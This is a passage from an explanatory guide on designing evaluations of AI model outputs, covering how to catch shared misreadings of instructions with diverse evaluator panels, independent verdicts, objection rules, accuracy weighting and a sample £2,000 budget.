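Next, each evaluator writes down what the instruction asks for before seeing any output. An output that reflects one reading can make that reading seem natural. The written statement also lets the team compare the evaluator's reading with the handbook, even if the evaluator later approves every output.

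Asking evaluators to write down their readings could also find more misreadings. Suppose 12% of evaluators read the stamps day-first, but only half of them would notice that an output conflicts with their reading. Among 24 evaluators, the chance that at least one objects is 77%. If all 24 write down how they read the dates, the chance that at least one reveals the day-first reading is 95%. A general request to restate the task might not reveal how they read the dates, so it's better to ask them to work through an example by hand.

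This step is also untested, but a study of fact-checking offers related evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges a claim and a set of evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. In one case, the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia in healthy people, but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for a long time. The reference label was therefore "conflicting", but a panel of three judges answered "refutes" with 96% average confidence.

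Xu then had four newer judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. The table shows how many of 150 claims with conflicting evidence they wrongly labelled as supported or refuted.

| Judge | Verdict without a list | Verdict after listing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 |

Writing the list helped three of the four judges, but they often ignored what they had written. In 18 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 27 remaining errors, its list contained evidence against its verdict. An evaluator could likewise write down the right reading of an instruction and then fail to apply it. Someone should therefore check the statements against the handbook rather than assume that the verdicts follow from them.

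### Keep the verdicts apart

Each evaluator should give a verdict and the reasons for it independently, before any discussion. The reasons show whether an objection concerns the meaning of the instruction, a slip, or a difference in values.

The case for having evaluators work separately is also mostly an inference, since none of the panel studies described so far compared evaluators who worked alone with evaluators who had seen each other's verdicts. But sharing verdicts could make objections less likely. If 10% of a pool would object to an output, 20 evaluators working alone have an 88% chance of producing at least one objection. If half of the objectors would change their minds after seeing that everyone else approved, the chance falls to 64%.

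Discussion is still useful after the team has recorded the separate verdicts, because an evaluator who objected by mistake can withdraw the objection. But the team should keep the original verdicts, in case the majority has talked someone out of a correct reading.

### How many evaluators, and how many items?

The right number of evaluators depends on what the evaluation is for. Resnick and colleagues show that when there is no single right answer, combining evaluators' verdicts by majority vote can distort a score. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a set offensive, and a program labels them all offensive. Its labels match those of a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, those of a majority of three 65% of the time, and those of the majority of a very large panel 100% of the time. They recommend scoring the program against one person at a time and averaging the results.

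They also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the size of the smallest human panel whose combined verdicts score better than the program's. To find it, they set aside some people's labels for scoring, form panels of different sizes from the remaining people, and plot the average score for each size. The curve also shows how much each additional person improves a panel.

Rater equivalence can't reveal a shared misreading. If everyone at the grant office reads the date stamps month-first, a model that does the same will score 100%, and no panel will beat it. Resnick and colleagues prove that when there is an objectively right answer, no reference labels exist, and every error matters equally, no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score. A larger panel can even misrank two programs that a single evaluator would rank correctly. They consider this combination of conditions uncommon,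 but a misread instruction often meets all three.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They simulated two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart reliably. The table shows that number, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

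| Material rated | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the full spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness of posts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

Rating many items once or twice each is better when only the majority label matters, but when the range of opinion matters, it is better to have many people rate fewer items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team divides them well.

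Earlier results seem to conflict, perhaps largely because the studies measured different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating items once gave more stable results than rating half as many items twice, whereas *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found benefits from as many as 100 ratings per item.

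These simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for the same people usually rating many items. When they modelled the toxicity ratings as batches rated by the same people, the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500. A person who misreads one item will probably misread the next, so extra ratings from the same person add less information than they seem to.

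All of this concerns telling two models apart. Finding a misreading is a different problem. Suppose a misreading affects a share f of the outputs, a share q of evaluators would notice it on any affected output, and n evaluators each judge t outputs chosen at random. The chance that somebody notices is then approximately:

1 − (1 − q[1 − (1 − f)ᵗ])ⁿ

Suppose a pool makes 200 judgments, with f at 20% and q at 6%. Five people who judge 40 outputs each have a 27% chance of finding the misreading, compared with 67% for 20 people who judge ten each and 91% for 200 people who judge one each. Spreading the judgments over more people improves the chance of detection, but each person has to be recruited and briefed.

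Adding AI judges costs little, but the benefit soon shrinks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a model in which the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item, and concludes that the number of judges matters less than how strongly their errors are correlated. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, the model predicts that a majority of three will be right 82% of the time and a majority of nine 84%, compared with 90% and 98% for independent judges. Like the similar models described earlier, this one can overstate a panel's accuracy in cases like the date stamps.

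### Send objections to someone who can settle the meaning

An objection should go to someone who can find out what the instruction means, such as its author, rather than back to the panel for another vote. This follows from Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal an error that every evaluator shares.

The person who settles objections needs more than two possible answers. The output is wrong if the model misread the instruction, but it stands if the evaluator did. If the instruction allowed both readings, its author has to choose one and rewrite it. If the evaluator understood the rule but disagrees with it, whoever sets the policy decides.

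Sometimes the anchor is a later event. Resnick and colleagues give the example of radiology, where a biopsy or surgery shows whether a tumour was present. Such results may arrive too late to correct the original verdict, but a team can still use them to check its evaluators.

### Majority rule and the outvoted objector

Xu's original panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini shows how often majority rule overrides a correct dissenting vote. The panel wrongly labelled 28 of the 150 conflicting claims as supported or refuted. All three votes were available for 27 of these. The judges were unanimous on 14, and on the other 13 one judge voted against a one-sided verdict and was outvoted.

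When Xu changed the rule so that one vote for "conflicting" was enough, the panel correctly identified 89% of the conflicting claims, up from 77%. But on claims with one-sided evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 67%.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common conflicting claims are. Xu deliberately included many of them. In the development set that supplied most of the other claims, only 38 of 500 were conflicting and 427 were one-sided. If the new rule gained and lost correct verdicts at the same rates there, it would gain about five and lose about 47. That would make it a poor way to decide the final verdict, though it could still be a good way to choose claims for review.

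A compromise is to reject an item when several judges object, even if they are fewer than a majority. *Beyond Consensus* tested this with 14 AI judges that assessed whether feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. Majority rule caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught more, though still only 31%, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Finding that four was the best threshold required human labels.

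A better use of the labels was to estimate how often each judge approves valid and invalid feedback, and correct the scores accordingly. The largest error in a model's overall score was then 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-objection rule. The correction assumes that judges' error rates stay the same for new models, which would not hold for a model that shares the judges' misreading.

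*LEXam* (2025) applied a rule similar to the any-flag rule to law exam answers, taking the lowest score that any AI judge gave. This worked better than relying on any single judge, which makes sense if judges are usually too generous. The same rule would have made scores less accurate for the English learners' essays, which the AI judges marked too low.

### How accuracy weighting can punish the right reader

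A team can give more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate, instead of counting every vote equally. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method estimates accuracy without reference labels, by repeatedly comparing each evaluator's verdicts with the pool's combined verdicts.

Suppose five evaluators judge the 200 applications. Four read the stamps month-first and one reads them day-first. Each also makes four careless mistakes, all on different applications among the 160 that the date format doesn't affect. A simplified version of the method works like this:

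1. Take the majority verdict on each application. It is right on the 160 unaffected applications and wrong on the other 40.
2. Compare each evaluator with the majority. Each month-first reader matches it on 196 applications, and the day-first reader on 156.
3. Turn these estimated accuracies into weights, using the formula ln[p / (1 − p)].
4. Vote again with the new weights, and repeat until the verdicts stop changing. Here they don't change at all, so the estimates stand.

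| | Each month-first reader | Day-first reader |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 78% | 98% |
| Estimated accuracy | 98% | 78% |
| Weight | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The method has exactly reversed the evaluators' accuracies, and it gives each person who misread the stamps three times the weight of the person who didn't. The full method estimates separate rates for each kind of mistake, but it relies on the same agreement among evaluators.

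Weighting can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose a panel has three month-first readers and two day-first readers, with the same careless mistakes as before. Each month-first reader also gives the right verdict on two of the 40 affected applications, a different two for each. On those six applications, the majority is right by three votes to two. After the first round, each month-first reader has a weight of 3.18 and each day-first reader 1.45. The three correct votes total 6.08 and the two wrong ones 6.36, so the panel changes all six verdicts from right to wrong.

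The method's record on real data is mixed. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with majority rule on six datasets. The method did better on three, in one case by 70.5% to 60.0%. On two others it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority. Shared errors are one possible reason, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Trustworthy labels largely solve this problem. If the office used the handbook to settle ten of the affected applications, the day-first reader would be right on all ten and the other readers would be wrong on all of them. But labels don't make correlated judges independent, and even with labels, the weighting methods that Kohli tried recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

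Some tools go further and flag evaluators that may be unreliable. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, includes a statistical test for "rogue judges" whose scores differ from the rest. If only one evaluator read an instruction correctly, its scores would also differ, and it would look like a rogue judge. The framework also displays each judge's reasoning, which a team should read before removing any judge.

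### Modelling what the judges share

CARE is designed to separate the quality of an output from other things that influence several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It uses the correlations between the judges' scores to distinguish direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It then selects one factor to represent quality and weights each judge by how strongly its scores follow that factor.

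Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 small models as judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its average error was about 13% lower than majority voting's, and on the best one it was 27% lower. On five of the other six datasets, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method. But the version that did best on two of them did worse than a simple majority on three others, so a team would also have to choose the right version.

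Misreadings make it hard to tell which factor is quality. By default, one version of CARE assumes it is the factor the judges share most strongly. If only some judges read the stamps month-first, their reading might appear as a separate, weaker factor that CARE could remove, but if most or all of them do, CARE would treat the misreading as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful, but this helps only if the raters read the instruction correctly.

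Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to make explicit whose values count. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge an item, then lets the team choose which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. The team can also give more seats to people who hold a minority reading, but only if it already knows who they are.

### The cost of listening to everyone

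The any-flag rule keeps the objections that majority rule discards, but it can create a lot of review work. If each of 20 evaluators independently and wrongly flags 3% of sound outputs, about 54% of sound outputs (0.97²⁰) get no flags and the other 46% go to review.

Requiring more objections reduces false alarms but also the chance of finding a misreading. The last column of this table assumes that 6% of evaluators would notice the misreading.

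| Objections needed, of 20 evaluators | Sound outputs flagged | Chance of flagging the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 71% |
| 2 | 12% | 34% |
| 3 | 2% | 11% |

A better way to cut the review load is to ask every evaluator who objects for an alternative reading, such as "04/05 means 4 May". If this removed two thirds of the false alarms, so that each evaluator wrongly flagged 1% of sound outputs, 18% would go to review. But the requirement might silence evaluators who sense a problem but can't name it, like the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. A team could let them record doubts separately, and look at those doubts only if several concern the same kind of output.

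The team can also group similar objections across outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 20 evaluators would raise about 200 false objections to 1,000 sound outputs. If these rest on 30 different readings, the author has to answer 30 questions rather than 200. The day-first evaluator's 40 objections at the grant office raise one question, which can be settled by checking the handbook once. These savings are hypothetical, because no study described here measured them. Someone also has to decide which objections are the same.

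### When to spend the money on something else

One evaluator who knows the right answer can be more useful than a large pool. If the author of the grant office's handbook checked 20 of the model's 200 verdicts at random, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of the 40 affected applications. Using such an evaluator is the best choice when one is available. It fails when the chosen evaluator lacks the necessary knowledge, as with the waves in the water tank.

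A clearer instruction is the better choice when the team already knows which words cause trouble, because it helps the model and every later evaluator. Xu compared a prompt that only named the four verdicts with one that also explained when to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. With the short prompt, the four newer judges wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. With the detailed prompt, they did so on 21% to 48%, and they also wrongly answered "conflicting" less often. However, the added text could mislead all its readers in the same way, as the worked examples apparently did in Rhodes's study of legal requirements.

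An executed test makes sense when someone has settled the meaning and the correct result follows mechanically. Once the office knows that the stamps put the day first, a short program can check every date, now and after each change to the model. A program written before then would only apply its author's reading of the stamps.

A varied pool is most useful when nobody knows what the model might have misread, or who would notice.

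### A design for £2,000

Suppose the grant office has £2,000 to check the model's 200 verdicts before using it on thousands more, and the handbook's author can spare five hours. The prices are invented to illustrate the choices.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| List possible misreadings and choose 60 verdicts | £200 |
| Recruit and brief 24 evaluators, at £25 each | £600 |
| 240 judgments with reasons, at £2 each | £480 |
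| Three AI judges from different developers, on all 200 verdicts | £20 |
| Five hours of the author's time, at £60 an hour | £300 |
| Rewrite the instruction, rerun the model and write a date-checking program | £400 |

The author starts by checking 20 random verdicts, which takes an hour and will probably expose the date mistake. The evaluators are there to catch mistakes that depend on facts the author doesn't know. Perhaps one branch's stamping machine prints the month first, and only the people who open the post know this.

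The office therefore recruits six people from each of four groups: post-room staff, grant officers, past applicants and people from outside the office. Half of the 60 verdicts are ones where the listed readings lead to different answers, and the other half are chosen at random. Each evaluator writes down how they understand the task, works through one example, and then judges ten verdicts alone. Every verdict gets one evaluator from each group.

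With four evaluators per verdict, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, about 11% of sound verdicts would draw an objection, or at most seven of the 60. The author can settle these in the remaining four hours, along with any real problems and any written readings that differ from the handbook. AI judges' objections go to the author only if they contain a reading nobody has raised yet. The author's rulings on the 30 random verdicts also give a rough estimate of accuracy, but if the true figure is 80%, the estimate could easily be off by 14 percentage points either way.

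The office could instead spend the £1,080 for human evaluators on three people who judge about 167 verdicts each. That would produce twice as many judgments as the 24 evaluators would, but a misreading would be more likely to go unnoticed. If 6% of people would notice it, three evaluators have a 17% chance of finding it, while the 24 have a 77% chance, provided that each of the 24 sees at least one affected verdict.

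Even if none of the 24 evaluators objects, the office can't rule out a misreading that few people would notice. If only 1% of people would notice it, there is a 79% chance that all 24 will miss it.
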